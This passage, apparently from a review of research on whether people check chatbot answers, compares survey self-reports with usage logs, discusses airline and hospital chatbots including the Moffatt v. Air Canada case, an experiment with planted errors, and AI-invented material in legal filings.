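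|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own descriptions | 33 | 115 | 51 |
| Logged visits to ordinary websites | 82 | 54 | 63 |

Most people described a rule, such as checking when an answer sounded wrong, but the logs show that most of them did the same thing every time. Some of the gap arises because the survey asked people how they decided, which prompted them to give a rule. Someone who checked all six answers because they all sounded doubtful could also truthfully say that she checks only doubtful answers. But people may also invent a reason for a habit afterwards, and a survey can't distinguish these cases.

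Self-reports and logs can differ even if everybody is honest and remembers perfectly. Suppose someone gets 50 chatbot answers in a week and checks the four that matter to her. She could truthfully say in a survey that she routinely checks important answers, but her checking rate in the logs would be 8%, because logs count every answer equally, including the ones about film plots and synonyms. By the cost model, she may be checking about as much as she should. Checking also doesn't have to be a sign of distrust, just as a person can proofread a letter from a colleague she thinks highly of.

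People may also overstate their checking because it sounds responsible, though they don't always. In a survey across 45 markets that Cho and Lim cite, only 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But like a log of clicks, this question misses checking done outside the chatbot's links. A participant in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who searched the web for every question, and never opened the chatbot's own links, could truthfully say she never clicked through.

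### Chatbots that belong to an organisation

All of these records come from general-purpose chatbots or from experiments. But many people use chatbots on the websites of airlines, hospitals or public offices. They may see less reason to check those answers, since the organisation should know its own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

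Nobody seems to know how often customers check such answers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on these advisors and found few studies of real use, so they relied mostly on related experiments. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism.

In one of the six, Liu and colleagues logged 77 people using a chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, with plausible errors planted in its answers. The people who accepted more of the errors often copied whole paragraphs, started without reading the task properly and kept going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. Researchers and organisations could look for similar patterns in their own logs, although copying a correct paragraph does no harm.

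Some people skip or fail the check even in court, where they have much more at stake and a judge and an opposing lawyer are likely to look for the mistake. By the middle of May 2026, a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI. These records can't be used to calculate how often people check, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer caught the invented case in time.
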